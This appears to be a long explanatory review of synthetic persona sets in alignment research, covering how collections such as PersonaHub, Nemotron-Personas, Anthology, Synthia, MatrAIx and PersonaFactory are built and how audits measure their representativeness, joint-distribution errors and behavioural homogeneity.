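# Representativeness and Homogeneity of Synthetic Persona Sets in Alignment Research

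## What is a synthetic persona set, and what is it used for in alignment research?

A synthetic persona is a profile of an invented person that a researcher gives to a language model to act out. Some are a single sentence, and others are tables with dozens of rows. A persona set is a collection of these profiles meant to represent a group of users or a whole population. Alignment researchers use personas in place of human participants. The model answers as the person in the profile might, and the researcher treats the answer as evidence about users.

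*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 1,586 profiles modelled on the US population and prints one of them in full. It describes a 73-year-old woman, born in the Philippines and now a US citizen, who has retired from a managerial job. She is married, has a bachelor's degree and an income of $178,900, supports the Democrats, gardens, and tends to gesture when she talks. A researcher might show a language model this profile, a question such as whether people should go on working past 65, and two draft answers from an AI assistant. The model picks the answer it judges this woman would prefer, and the researcher records that choice as her preference. A dataset of many thousands of these choices can be used to train an assistant or grade one. Researchers then draw conclusions about people, for example that the assistant suits Americans with differing values, or suits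 them better than a rival assistant does.

No real retired woman took part, so the claim holds only if the set contains such women in about the right numbers and the model chooses as they would. The choices also have to vary, because real 73-year-old Democrats who garden do not all prefer the same draft.

### Who writes the profiles and who plays them

The generator model writes the personas and the simulator model answers as them, though one model can do both jobs. Castricato and colleagues took ages, occupations and similar facts from census records, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the more personal entries and play the personas. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a test of how well an assistant tracks a user's preferences, separates these jobs. One role expands a short seed description into demographics, a life story and a list of preferences. Another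 role plays the resulting user in conversation, and three judge models, each from a different lab, annotate what the user has revealed.

The distinction matters because errors from the two models show up in different places. If a generator model writes too many software engineers, anyone can see this by counting the profiles. But a simulator model may play the engineers and the farmers in the same way, and that problem shows up only in the personas' answers.

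Counting engineers is useful only if the count can be compared with the count in a reference population, the real group that the set is supposed to resemble. That group needs a stated date and a stated definition, because the definition determines who belongs in the set. For example, the second profile that Castricato and colleagues print is of a ten-year-old girl who is listed as too young to have political views. She belongs in a set meant to represent US residents, but not in one meant to represent US voters.

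A set can match its reference population at two levels. The marginal distribution is how one attribute, such as age, is spread across the set. The joint distribution is how combinations of attributes are spread, such as age together with employment. Take a hundred personas of whom fifty are over 65 and fifty are retired. The retired fifty may be the same people as the over-65s. They may also be the other fifty, in which case every old person in the set has a job and every young one has a pension. The marginals are identical in both cases. In symbols, a marginal is a sum over the joint distribution,

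P(a) = Σ_b P(a, b),

and since many different joint distributions add up to the same marginals, nobody can work backwards from the marginals to the joint. Nor can a researcher simply look the joint distribution up. The profiles in *PERSONA* have 33 attributes, and even if each attribute had only two possible values there would be 2³³ combinations, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

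Representativeness is how closely a set's attributes or answers match those of its reference population. Support coverage is how much of the range of possible people the set includes, however rare they are. The two can conflict. A random sample of a hundred people has about a 90% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up one person in a thousand. A researcher looking for users whom an assistant fails would want someone from that group in the set, but including even one person in a set of a hundred would make the group ten times as common as it is in the population.

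### The wrong people, or the right people played alike

Survey researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *3.3 The total survey error framework*, from *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik traces survey error to representation (who the researcher talks to) and measurement (what the researcher learns from them). If either the sample or the questions are bad, the estimates will be bad too, even if the other is perfect.

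The same split carries over to personas, and a line of algebra makes it exact. Write x for a profile and y for an answer. The share of a population that gives answer y is

p(y) = Σ_x p(x) · p(y | x).

The persona set supplies p(x), the share of people with each profile, and the simulator model supplies p(y | x), the distribution of answers among people who share a profile. Either can be wrong even when the other is right.

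Suppose that a quarter of a population is retired, and that 80% of retired people and 40% of everyone else support some policy, so true support is 50%. A persona set in which half the people are retired gives 60%, even with a flawless simulator. A set with the correct share of retired people gives the correct total of 50% even if the simulator gives every persona a 50% chance of support. But that simulator erases the difference between the two groups, which makes the set useless for finding out whether an assistant serves retired people.

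Homogeneity means that the personas vary less, in their profiles or their behaviour, than the people they stand for. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use "persona collapse" for the behavioural kind, in which differently described personas converge on a few patterns. In their opening example, Qwen3-32B gives the same answer, 3 ("neutral") on a five-point scale, to a socially sensitive question for two personas that differ on many attributes. They distinguish collapse from persona fidelity, which is how well a simulated person expresses the traits in the profile. A simulator with high fidelity could still collapse, for example by making every introvert recognisably introverted but otherwise identical. It could also combine collapse within groups with stereotype exaggeration, which makes the differences between groups larger than they really are.

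A researcher can isolate the second failure by copying the profiles from real people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, did this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave each persona one respondent's attributes and compared its answers to 15 attitude questions with that respondent's own. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. People with the same profile mostly disagree for reasons that the profile does not contain, and the models left out most of that disagreement. The models also shifted whole distributions. A third of the real respondents called themselves "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. The choice of people cannot explain that gap, because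 the personas were copied from the same respondents. Both models are inexpensive ones from 2025, so the gap may well differ in newer models.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison using conversations instead of survey items. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models and judge them, then had GPT-4o simulate each person in the same experiment. As in the retirement example, the aggregate result was good: the simulated users ranked the four models much as the humans had. But they were far worse at predicting what any particular person preferred, and they were much more alike than the people they simulated.

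### Why researchers use personas anyway

Researchers usually use synthetic personas instead of real people's profiles because of cost and privacy. *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, a position paper that otherwise criticizes current methods, acknowledges that collecting detailed profiles from real people is very expensive and that privacy constraints make it harder still. Synthetic personas avoid the privacy problem because invented people have no confidential records to leak.

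The money is not always the obstacle, though. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, which comes to about £5,500 for all 530. That is a small sum for an AI company. But it bought judgements on four particular models, and a fifth model would need the participants back. Castricato and colleagues give this as their reason for using synthetic users: with human respondents, researchers cannot evaluate each new method under the same conditions, whereas a persona can answer the same question any number of times. (This is true only for as long as the simulator model itself remains available in the same version.)

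Researchers put persona sets to several uses, and the two failures do not matter equally for all of them.

One use is to produce preference data, records of which of two answers a user prefers. Developers need this data for post-training, which turns a base model that only predicts text into an assistant. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations to suit the reader. Its preference data came from language models playing readers with different profiles, which avoided the cost of asking real readers. Homogeneity among simulated readers does lasting harm here, because the trained system inherits whatever they have in common.

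Castricato and colleagues built *PERSONA* to test pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. Such tests need a persona set that is representative and whose members really differ, because the results are used to draw conclusions about a population and the disagreement within it. A personalization benchmark has the narrower purpose of testing whether a model adapts its answers to an individual user. It also needs users who really differ, but the set doesn't have to be representative if researchers claim nothing about how common each kind of user is.

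Simulated users write the human side of a conversation with an assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that they are needed because training and testing an assistant takes many long conversations, and access to people is limited. Simulated users need not have elaborate profiles, and the choice of simulator model can matter a great deal. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of AI agents on the same set of retail customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

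Personas also serve as seeds for training data. A developer might ask a model to write a maths problem that a truck driver would pose, then one that a midwife would pose, in the hope that varied personas will yield varied problems. PersonaHub, a collection of about a billion short personas drawn from web text, exists for this purpose. Seeding depends heavily on support coverage and hardly at all on representativeness. Problems arise when someone uses a set made for seeding to represent users, as the benchmark with the three judges does with its PersonaHub seeds. The benchmark selects 50 personas per language to be as different from one another as possible, which is a sensible way to get variety but doesn't show how common such users are.

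### What published studies report about their personas

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 peer-reviewed papers, is the most systematic account of actual practice. The team searched for the word "persona" in the titles and abstracts of papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 at seven major conferences on AI, human-computer interaction and AI ethics, and at the computational linguistics conferences in the ACL Anthology. Full papers qualified if they reported experiments on at least one pretrained large language model. Two authors independently screened every candidate, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and consulted a third when they could not agree.

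The first author drafted the coding scheme from a small random sample of the papers. Four authors then tested it on a shared subset and revised it where they had disagreed. Two researchers coded each paper with the final version.

Batzner and colleagues sort the personas into five formats:

- "I am" statements, in which the persona speaks as the user ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids").
- "You are" instructions, which assign the model a role, such as a person from New York City.
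- Bare preferences, such as a love of going to Disney World.
- Real conversations, from which researchers extract a persona implicit in what someone wrote.
- Survey responses, in which a row of tabular data becomes a profile. The retired manager from *PERSONA* belongs here.

The fourth format sounds the most lifelike, but most papers that use it rely on versions of PersonaChat, a dataset in which paid crowdworkers chatted while playing profiles that researchers assigned them.

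Of the 63 papers, 27 (43%) aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population" with their personas. A quarter aimed to represent the users of some platform, 11% fictional characters or simulations, 8% geographic groups, 8% occupational groups, and 5% patients or other healthcare populations. Personalization in general was the main task in 44% of the papers, while 16% addressed a specific domain such as medicine.

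Only 22 papers (35%) explicitly discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative, and discussing this does not make the personas representative. The other 41 papers did not discuss it. That omission is reasonable for a paper about movie characters, which have no population to represent, but only about seven papers used fictional characters.

In 38 papers (60%), the interaction was artificial and unlikely to resemble how anyone uses a chatbot. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to imagine a politically liberal person who opposes military expansion, which is seldom how real users introduce themselves.

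The attributes that the papers name in their main text show which differences between people the researchers had in mind. Twenty-five papers named gender, 19 age, 17 race or ethnicity, 16 political views, 14 education and 12 religion. Fewer named non-binary gender (seven), disability, language or economic status (five each), sexual orientation (three) or veteran status (one). Thirty papers named no such attribute. Economic status and language were rarely named, even though either could plausibly change what a person needs from an assistant.

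A third of the papers (21) used an existing persona dataset unchanged, and another 10 made only minor changes to one. Most papers linked to some supplementary material, but the links often led to a few sample personas or an incomplete script. The review therefore codes what papers report about their personas and does not measure the persona sets themselves.

From the coding scheme Batzner and colleagues derive a checklist for future studies, under six headings:

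- Application: which task and capability does the experiment test, and in what domain?
- Population: which group do the personas represent, through which attributes and in what format?
- Data source: did the researchers reuse, modify or create the personas, and how?
- Ecological validity: do the personas reflect the relevant users and rest on empirical evidence, and does the experiment resemble real use?
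- Reproducibility: have the researchers published the code, the complete persona set and adequate documentation?
- Generalizability: how do the results compare with baselines and across social groups, and do the authors disclose their funding, their own background and the limits of their personas?

The review acknowledges limits in its coverage. Searching for "persona" misses studies that use other terms, such as "synthetic respondents" or "simulated users", and the choice of venues leaves out most of social science and marketing, where personas have a longer history. The review also excludes preprints and workshop papers, so it was already missing some of the newest work when it was published, and it covers papers only up to April 2025. Its percentages describe a well-defined set of papers and may not hold for the field in late 2026.

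The checklist itself doesn't cover whether the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Nearly all of its questions about the personas concern who is in the set, where the profiles came from and whether the setting is realistic. A study could satisfy all six headings with profiles copied faithfully from a national survey, and its simulator model could still make four in five personas describe themselves as "quite interested" in politics.

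## How are persona sets built?

Personas combine information about real people with material that a language model made up, in widely varying proportions. In some sets, a census table supplies a persona's age, job and county before a language model adds the rest. In others, the model invents everything. The difference matters for checking a set, because a researcher can compare a persona's age with the census but has nothing to compare an invented hobby with.

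### From web text

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built PersonaHub, a collection of about a billion short personas, at Tencent AI Lab and described it in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They built it in two steps. In the first, text-to-persona, they showed a language model a piece of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The model proposed a paediatric nurse for a clinical guideline on giving injections to children, and a machine learning researcher for a passage about attention functions. Real people wrote most of the web text, but each persona is the model's guess, usually one or two sentences long, about who might be interested in the text, rather than a description of its author.

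This step misses people who leave little trace on the web, such as a child, a beggar or a behind-the-scenes member of a film crew. To include them, Ge and colleagues added a second step, persona-to-persona, in which the model is given a persona and describes someone close to that person. The paediatric nurse, for example, leads to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier. Ge and colleagues ran six rounds of this, citing the theory that six acquaintances are enough to link any two people. These rounds add no new information about real people. They do produce personas of children and beggars, but mostly as the people whom nurses and shelter workers deal with.

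Ge and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, first by comparing the words in the descriptions and then by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Personas with a similarity above 0.9 counted as duplicates. This left 1,015,863,523 personas, which they compare to about 13% of the world's population. The comparison holds only for size. The frequency of each kind of person depended on how many web pages suited them, and removing duplicates then erased much of that frequency information, since a thousand nearly identical truck drivers would be reduced to one or a few.

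None of this is a flaw in a collection made to seed training data, but researchers have also used the collection for other purposes. To simulate survey respondents, *Polypersona* (2025) selected several thousand of the 200,000 personas that Ge and colleagues first released. The choice of public file also matters, because in February 2025 the Tencent team added 370 million "expert" personas with extraordinary skills, and a random draw from those would contain few ordinary people.

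### From official statistics

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes Nemotron-Personas, a family of persona sets that covers seven countries in nine language variants. Meyer and Corneil's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes the four stages used to build it.

The first stage gives the persona a personality. Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the program draws a random score from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and cuts it off at 20 and 80. It then converts the score into one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and the label into a fixed description. The sample record that Meyer and Corneil print has a conscientiousness score of 72, which becomes "exceptionally organized", and an extraversion score of 41, which becomes "generally reserved".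 The mean and standard deviation are the usual scale for reporting such scores, and this stage uses no real person's test answers.

The language models in the later stages receive the descriptions, not the scores. Five traits with five labels each allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different personality descriptions, so in a set of a million people each description would appear 320 times on average. The description of someone average on every trait would appear far more often, because the middle label covers about 38% of a normal distribution and each of the two outermost labels only about 7%.

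The second stage supplies the demographics, and this is where real people come in. NVIDIA draws them from a probabilistic graphical model, which is a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with a table of probabilities attached to each attribute. In a simple version, the program draws an age from the country's age distribution. It then looks up how education is distributed among people of that age and draws a level of education, and then does the same for occupation, given both age and education. In symbols,

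P(age, education, occupation) = P(age) · P(education | age) · P(occupation | age, education).

A program that drew each attribute separately could produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years, to use Meyer and Corneil's example. NVIDIA's graphical model takes its probabilities from census tables, administrative records and public surveys, but such a model preserves only the dependencies that its builders put into the diagram. The next section covers audits of the Korean edition, which test how well its personas match real combinations of attributes.

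Suppose this stage turns the sample record into a 62-year-old retired electrician in Pittsburgh, another of Meyer and Corneil's examples. In the third stage, a language model is given his name, sex, age, occupation, location and personality descriptions, and is prompted to write a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies that fit the profile and avoid stereotypes. If the electrician restores old radios, the model generated that hobby to fit his profile rather than taking it from a survey of retired electricians.

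In the fourth stage, a second call to a language model turns all this into nine descriptions. Seven cover his work, finances, health, sport, interest in the arts, travel and food. The other two are a one-sentence summary and a full paragraph. The health description should include "very specific health conditions", but the prompt contains his age, background, interests, skills, goals and personality, and no medical statistics. Whether he has diabetes or a bad back therefore depends on what the model associates with such a man. If a researcher sampled diabetics from this set, their ages and jobs would trace back to official tables, but the model would have made up the rate of diabetes in the set.

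The US edition draws on Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and covers more than 560 occupations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) puts its size at 6 million personas, but *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which compares persona collections as of August 2026, lists 1 million. NVIDIA is probably counting descriptions, and each invented person has several. Its announcement gives a total of 936 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would be 156 per person for 6 million people, too few for a complete record. The lower number is probably the better one to use as a sample size.

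Meyer and Corneil also report how these personas are used in training. For Nemotron 3 Super, one of NVIDIA's language models, the company joined persona records end to end to make very long training documents. In training data for tool use, one model plays a user with a persona from the US set while another plays the agent helping that user. Random personas vary the scenarios in formal logic problems. Personas also seed the prompts that teach the model to refuse sensitive requests, as well as general chat data for Nemotron Super and the smaller Nemotron Nano. The Japanese edition served the same purpose for a Japanese model.

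Variety is enough for long documents and logic problems, but the refusal data needs more because Meyer and Corneil say that demographically diverse personas ensure that refusals generalize across user populations, which is a claim about real users. Their article doesn't compare the model with one trained without the personas, so the claim explains their design choice but is not yet evidence that it worked.

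### From life stories and social media posts

Researchers can also start with a life story and work out the demographics afterwards. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) gave base models the open-ended prompt "Tell me about yourself." They kept the wording simple because academic language produced more highly educated narrators. They used base models because post-trained models gave short, evasive answers. The resulting set, Anthology, contains about 10,000 first-person stories. The narrators are fictional, but the models learned to write such stories from text by real people. One narrator is in their 60s, grew up hungry in the backwoods, and remembers a mother who spent the child's whole allowance on red roses.

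A story need not mention the narrator's age or income. Moon and colleagues therefore had a language model answer demographic questions as the narrator, several times over, and recorded the answers as probabilities. They then matched stories to real people who had answered surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The score for respondent i and story j is

w(i, j) = Π_l P(d_jl = t_il),

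where t_il is the respondent's value for attribute l and d_jl is the narrator's. In other words, it multiplies together the probabilities that the narrator shares each of the respondent's attributes. One method gives every respondent a different story and maximizes the total score. The other, greedy matching, gives each respondent the best-scoring story even if someone else already has it. Finally, Moon and colleagues attached the respondent's demographics to the matched story. The finished persona combines a real person's demographics with an invented life.

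They tested the personas on three Pew surveys, using six to eight questions from each. They compared the simulated and real answers by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Zero means identical distributions. On a survey about biomedical and food issues, Llama-3-70B scored 0.227 with greedily matched stories, 0.238 with a plain list of demographic questions and answers, and 0.254 with a short factual biography. Two random halves of the real respondents differed by 0.057, so the stories helped slightly but most of the gap remained. With Mixtral-8x22B, however, the short biography beat the greedily matched stories on the other two surveys. The 18% improvement reported in the abstract corresponds to greedy matching against random matching, so it measures the value of matching rather than of stories.

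The stories also worked better for some groups than others. On the same survey, the distance was 0.200 for respondents aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those over 65. It was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. Moon and colleagues conclude that including minorities in proportion is not enough, because small groups then have few stories to choose from and get poorer matches. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform built on Anthology, keeps the labelling and matching but prompts base models with questions from an interview study, the American Voices Project.

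Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, put more real material into the story itself. They collected public posts from the social network Bluesky, removed names and other identifying details, and had a language model, Gemma-3-27B, turn each user's posts into a first-person life story. They kept only English posts, and only users who had posted between 100 and 1,000 times over two years. With fewer posts, the model wrote very short stories or made things up, and longer histories did not fit into its context window. About 650,000 users remained, from which they drew a random sample of roughly 3,000. These limits excluded people who read without posting, as well as the heaviest posters.

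Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the life stories of 250 personas into single claims and checked each claim against the user's posts. The posts supported 75% of the claims when the generator model had more than 200 posts to work from, and 58% when it had fewer than 20.

They matched the personas to Pew respondents in the same way as Moon and colleagues and averaged the results over nine combinations of models. On a survey about AI and human enhancement, Synthia's distance from the real answers was 0.38 and Anthology's was 0.43. On a survey about biomedical and food issues, both distances were 0.35 to two decimal places. The real respondents' benchmarks were 0.08 and 0.06, so both sets remained far from the people they represented. Anthology had scored 0.227 on the biomedical survey in its creators' own test, so the experimental set-up, including which models gave the answers, evidently affected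 the result more than the choice of persona set did.

Building agents from long interviews (covered in a later section) leaves less for a model to fill in, but it requires finding and interviewing people.

### From very large lists of attributes

The two newest sets describe each persona with a long list of attributes instead of a story. An earlier set, *DeepPersona*, also did this, with several hundred attributes compiled from real conversations with ChatGPT. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,290 attributes, from age and religiosity to knitting and a preference for terse code comments. It contains 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive, and is meant for testing AI systems and other digital products on simulated users before release.

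Nearly all of the records are synthetic and come from a graphical model much larger than the one in the formula above. Li and colleagues started with population statistics from sources such as the United Nations and the World Bank. They linked two attributes only where a source reports how one varies with the other, which produced 6,999 links, under 1% of the possible pairs. Attributes without a direct link can still be correlated through a chain of links or through one of 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, but many real correlations will be missing because nobody has published the relevant table.

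For each attribute, the probability of a value v is proportional to

π(v) · r(v) · m(v).

Here π is how common the value is in the whole population, r raises or lowers it based on what the program has already drawn for this persona, and m is 0 for forbidden combinations and 1 for all others. Li and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for English proficiency. In the whole population, 30% have none, 30% basic, 25% fluent and 15% native proficiency. For a North American whose primary language is English, r raises the native share and m rules out "none". The shares become 75% native, 22% fluent and 3% basic. Keeping r and m separate is a good idea because it lets the program exclude impossible personas without also excluding rare ones.

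The public release has 999,847 records, of which 400,000 are synthetic and 599,847 derive from real people. Of the whole release, 32% comes from Wikipedia biographies, 11% from a survey of software developers by the website Stack Overflow, 10% from Amazon customers' reviews, and 6% from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US residents. Fewer than 2,000 records come from two smaller sources. A field stays empty where the evidence doesn't support a value. The survey records, for example, draw on only 18 coded variables.

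Li and colleagues acknowledge that these sources do not represent the population. They chose the synthetic records to compensate, so that the release as a whole approximates world figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence, in what they describe as a best-effort match on four marginal distributions. This matching can correct the average age, but almost a third of the people in the set are still notable enough to have a Wikipedia biography. Li and colleagues call for human studies before anyone applies their results to real populations.

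*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a set of 743,010 adult personas from 177 countries, designed to type like real users. Each persona has a background, including an attitude to AI and a level of digital fluency, and a writing style, covering capitalization, typing errors, emoji and a sample message. The personas are mainly used to rewrite the user's side of existing conversations for training data. Doan and colleagues state that they do not claim the personas show how members of any nationality or profession really communicate.

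This set is based on few statistics. The team compiled lists of countries, sub-regions and 575 occupations by hand, a program drew from the lists, and three open language models wrote the rest. The team had the program draw occupation independently of region because, when the two were linked, many of the Swiss profiles were watchmakers or software engineers and many of those from Eastern Europe and Asia were farm workers. A fourth language model judged every profile for coherence, plausibility, realism and stereotyping, and the pipeline repaired some profiles before judging them again. The judge kept 95.5% of the candidates. A further filter removed another 17,092 profiles by discarding near-duplicates and capping the number in any one cell.

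Doan and colleagues report that the finished set is younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than a representative population. The average age is 39.6, even though the set includes no children, and only 7.9% of the personas have low digital fluency. By design, about a quarter of the personas hold each of four attitudes to AI (pragmatic, sceptical, enthusiastic and naive), regardless of how common each attitude is among real users.

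### How construction removes unusual people

Builders add most of these steps to remove nonsensical personas, such as infants who work as surgeons. But the same steps can remove real kinds of people, often without leaving a record of who is missing.

Rejection counts understate how much consistency rules exclude. The 21 contradiction rules in *MatrAIx* rejected about one record in 42,000, but most of the exclusion happens earlier, when zeros in the formula prevent forbidden combinations from being generated. For example, the rule about English excludes an adult whose primary language is English but who lost the use of language after a stroke. Instructions to a generator model can also exclude people without producing any rejections to count. Doan and colleagues used a prompt instructing the model to make personas in their teens, 20s and 30s refer to current culture and not to obsolete technology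 such as cassettes. This prevents a cliché, but it also excludes a 25-year-old who collects cassettes.

LLM judges are harder to audit because they apply no written list of forbidden combinations. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used one to look for contradictions within life stories. It found at least one in 63% of Anthology's personas, 18% of Synthia's and 4% of a set written by humans, and it agreed with human annotators 69% of the time. Many of the contradictions are surely real errors. For example, one Anthology narrator places *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* at around the same time, when they are thirty years apart. But the example given for Synthia is someone born into a wealthy family who now wants to help their immigrant parents with living expenses. Families can lose money, so a judge that discarded this profile would discard a plausible person. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used their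 judge only to measure contradictions, whereas *PersonaFactory* uses one to choose which personas to keep. It also has a repair step that raises the digital fluency of people in technical jobs if it seems implausibly low.

A judge that accepts most profiles can still remove a large share of the unusual people from a persona set. If 1% of profiles describe unusual but possible people and the judge rejects half of them, the overall rejection rate rises by only half a percentage point, but the set loses half of the people an assistant may be most likely to fail.

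Caps and duplicate filters stop large groups from swamping small ones, which helps represent rare kinds of people, but they also reduce variety within large groups. If 10,000 personas share a cell and ten of them are unusual in a way the cell doesn't record, randomly cutting the cell to 500 removes all ten about 60% of the time. The duplicate filter in *MatrAIx* treats two synthetic records as the same person if they agree on 14 of the 1,290 attributes, however much they differ on the other 1,276. It removed about 253 million records, roughly a thousand times as many as the contradiction rules did.

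Independent sampling allows every combination of attributes, but it makes people rarer than they really are when their unusual attributes tend to occur together. Suppose that 10% of a population is over 75, that 10% has little experience with computers, and that half of the over-75s are in the second group. Then 5% of the population is in both groups. If a program draws the two attributes independently, only 10% × 10% = 1% of the personas are in both, so four in five of these people are missing even though both marginals are correct. The same thing happens in a graphical model wherever a link is missing. Independent sampling can also make rare people more common, such as a watchmaker in a country with hardly any.

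| Set | Source of attributes | Size | Intended population |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaHub | A model's guesses about who would read or write a web page | 1.02 billion; 200,000 in the first public file | None; the aim is variety in training data |
| Nemotron-Personas-USA | Official statistics for demographics, random draws for personality, language models for the rest | 6 million by NVIDIA's count, probably 1 million people | US population |
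| Anthology | Life stories from base models, matched to survey respondents | About 10,000 | US adults in a given survey |
| Synthia | Life stories that a model wrote from Bluesky posts, matched to survey respondents | About 3,000 in the main tests | US adults in a given survey |
| MatrAIx | Population statistics and a graphical model; biographies, reviews and surveys for some records | 8.3 billion; about 1 million public | Users of AI systems and digital products worldwide |
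| PersonaFactory | Draws from hand-made lists of places and occupations, language models for the rest | 743,010 | Adult chatbot users in 177 countries, with no claim to represent them |

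## Does matching official statistics make a persona set representative?

Suppose half the people in a population are women, 10% are engineers, and 20% of the engineers are women. A builder who knows only the first two figures might sample each persona's sex and occupation independently. The resulting persona set has the right number of women and of engineers, but half of its engineers are women instead of 20%.

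| | Population | Persona set |
|---|---|---|
| Women engineers | 2% | 5% |
| Men engineers | 8% | 5% |
| Other women | 48% | 45% |
| Other men | 42% | 45% |

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It adds up the differences between them and halves the total:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_c |q(c) − p(c)|.

Here c runs over the four rows of the table, p gives their shares in the population, and q gives their shares in the set. Each row is off by 0.03, so the TVD is ½ × 0.12 = 0.06. Identical distributions have a TVD of 0, and distributions with nothing in common have a TVD of 1. The TVD is also the largest error in the share of any group that combines some of these rows. The error is this large for the group made up of women engineers and men in other jobs, who are 44% of the population and 50% of the set.

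Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes go together within a single population:

V² = Σ (P(a, b) − P(a)P(b))² / (P(a)P(b)) ÷ (k − 1),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the two attributes and k is the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. It is 0 if the attributes are independent and 1 if the association is as strong as it can be. In the invented population, each row differs by 0.03 from its value under independence, which gives V² = 0.04 and V = 0.2. In the persona set V is 0, because the builder drew the attributes separately.

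The share of women among engineers is 30 percentage points too high in this set, but the TVD is only 0.06 because engineers are a tenth of the population. A researcher who used the set to find out what engineers want from an assistant would give women two and a half times their real weight.

NVIDIA's graphical model is designed to preserve links between attributes such as sex and occupation. Two audits tested how well it does this in its Korean edition, Nemotron-Personas-Korea, which contains a million adult personas. South Korea publishes unusually detailed statistics to compare the personas with.

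### Where the Korean personas go wrong

NVIDIA acknowledges in the dataset card for its personas that it treated some attributes as independent. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) compared the combinations of those attributes in the personas with official statistics. Where a suitable table existed, Bae divided Cramér's V in the persona set by Cramér's V in the official statistics. A ratio of 1 means the set keeps the full strength of the association, and 0 means the association has vanished. Bae flagged any ratio below 0.7.

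Age, sex and province, each taken alone, match the official figures well. Several combinations of other attributes do not.

| | Official or survey figure | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Women among managers | 19% | 40% |
| Women among craft workers | 11% | 25% |
| Women among machine operators | 10% | 29% |
| Women among clerical workers | 53% | 41% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 83% | 40% |
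| IT graduates in professional jobs | 65% | 26% |
| Engineering graduates in clerical jobs | 19% | 44% |
| Men on active military service | 26–29% (ages 19–22) | 1.1% (ages 19–25) |
| Men who have never married | 33% | 31% |
| Women who have never married | 24% | 21% |

Occupations in the set are more evenly mixed by sex than they are in reality, with more women in male-dominated jobs and fewer in female-dominated ones. The V ratio for sex and occupation is 0.578, which fails. Some of the real association survives, though. When Bae shuffled the personas' sex labels at random 1,000 times, no shuffle produced an association as strong as the one in the set.

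This verdict depends on how jobs are classified. The personas' occupations are free text, so Bae sorted them into the nine groups of the Korean classification, first with automatic rules and then by reviewing 757 job titles by hand. One decision, to count building guards as elementary labourers when every automated coder had put them in services, moved 28,754 records. With the reviewed titles, the ratio rises to between 0.713 and 0.725, and the set passes. The pass or fail result is therefore not very informative here, but the flattening appears under both methods. Women make up 29% of machine operators in each, about three times the real share.

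The mismatch between degree subject and occupation is larger, and sorting can't account for gaps of 40 points. The comparison group is imperfect because it consists of 11,823 recent graduates of four-year programs, surveyed in 2018, while the personas are of all ages. When Bae repeated the comparison using only personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees, the gaps for education, IT and health graduates widened.

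The set fails most clearly on military service. Korean men must serve, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and Bae estimates that over a quarter of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. Among the personas, the rate is 1.1% for men aged 19 to 25 and peaks at ages 31 to 35. Even if all the serving men aged 19 to 25 were 22 or under, the rate for ages 19 to 22 would be only about 2%. Testing an assistant with this set's young Korean men would therefore include almost no conscripts.

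Bae also checked two combinations that NVIDIA had not listed as independent, to make sure that it was possible to pass the test. Marital status by sex came within three percentage points of the official figures. First names also fit each generation, with names typical of the oldest Koreans belonging to 14% of personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born from 1990 to 2007. Bae acknowledges that these were fairly easy tests, because NVIDIA may have drawn the attributes directly from the same tables.

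Passing the V test does not guarantee a good match either. For sex, age and participation in the labour force, V is 0.42 in the set and 0.39 in the official statistics, so the set clearly passes. Yet 61% of the male personas aged 19 to 29 are in the labour force, compared with 45% of real men of that age, and participation among personas over 60 is about 13 points too low for both sexes. V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so a set can have nearly the right V even when the pattern across groups is wrong.

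To see how these errors affect downstream use, Bae trained a simple statistical model to predict occupation from a persona's sex, age and education. On personas it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of occupations almost perfectly, with a TVD of 0.001. On 816 employed people from the Korean General Social Survey, the TVD was 0.159. The model had learned patterns from the personas that don't hold among real Koreans.

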